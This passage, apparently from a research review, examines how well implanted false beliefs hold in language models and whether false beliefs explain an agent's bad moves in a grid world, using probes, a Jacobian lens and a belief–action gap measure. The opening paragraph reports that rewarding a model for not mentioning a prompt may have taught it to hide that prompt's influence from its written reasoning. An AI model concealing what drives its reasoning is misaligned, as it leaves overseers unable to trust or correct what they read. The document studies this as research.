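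The researchers then rewarded the model directly for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt, even in its written reasoning. This raised the model's scores on several other tests, but they acknowledge that it may only have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt.

As a separate check, the researchers used the *Jacobian lens*, a refinement of the logit lens, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's middle layers. The signal for false facts was strong in the original model, but in the trained models it was close to the signal for true facts. This is better evidence than the models' answers, because the reward didn't depend on the signal. But the lens was fitted to the original model, so it may be less accurate for the trained ones. The trained models also gave in to pushback more often than models trained on documents about a single fact.

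### Do bad actions come from false beliefs?

The experiments so far ask whether a model has a false belief. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* asks whether false beliefs explain bad choices. It covers 200 runs through the grid, with 3,194 decisions. For each decision, the researchers used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, whether it believed it had the key, and whether it believed the door was open. They also inferred how much the model valued each state from its choices. The *belief–action gap* is then

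$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\left[g(s, a')\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[g(s, a)\right]$$

Here a is the action the model took, g(s, a) is the inferred value of where that action leads from state s, and the average is over the states the model might believe it is in. A large gap means the model acted against its own beliefs and preferences.

The model's choices were more consistent with its estimated beliefs when it could reason before acting. The average gap between the two was 0.268, compared with 0.467 when it had to act immediately. But its beliefs were harder to read after reasoning: the probe found the model's exact location only 13.1 per cent of the time, down from 34.8. More accurate beliefs about its position therefore don't seem to explain the improvement.

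In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly said, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. The researchers also tracked the model's preferred action as it reasoned, and asked it six questions about its surroundings at each point. The preferred action changed 682 times, but an answer switched between correct and incorrect in only 14 of those cases. The model switched from a good action to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases.

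So some bad choices happen despite correct beliefs. But in the other 95 changes for the worse, at least one answer was wrong before or after the change, so false beliefs may have contributed. The study doesn't establish the cause of each failure. Its estimate of the model's values is also rough. The inferred values predicted only 45 per cent of the actions the model took after reasoning, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four directions.

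The gap would not reveal an inert false belief in any case. The delivery agent takes A when A is open and C when A is closed. Both choices are best according to its own estimates, so its gap is 0 every morning, including the mornings when it loses 4.

The study's other measurements come closer, because some concern moves the model did not make. In 15 states, the researchers checked both the model's reports and the probes' readings of which of the four neighbouring cells were blocked. The reports were right about all 60 cells, while the probes were right about 51 before reasoning and 53 after. Beckmann and colleagues' probes similarly read where the taxi would have ended up after turns it did not take.

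Both sets of probes detect where a move leads, but not how good the model thinks the result would be. The grid study assigns a value to the result of every move, but it infers those values from the model's choices, so the result of a move that the model always rejects could have almost any low value. To find out whether an agent thinks road B is worth 1 or 4, a researcher would have to use a probe to read that value from the agent's internal activity, then close road A and edit the encoded value.
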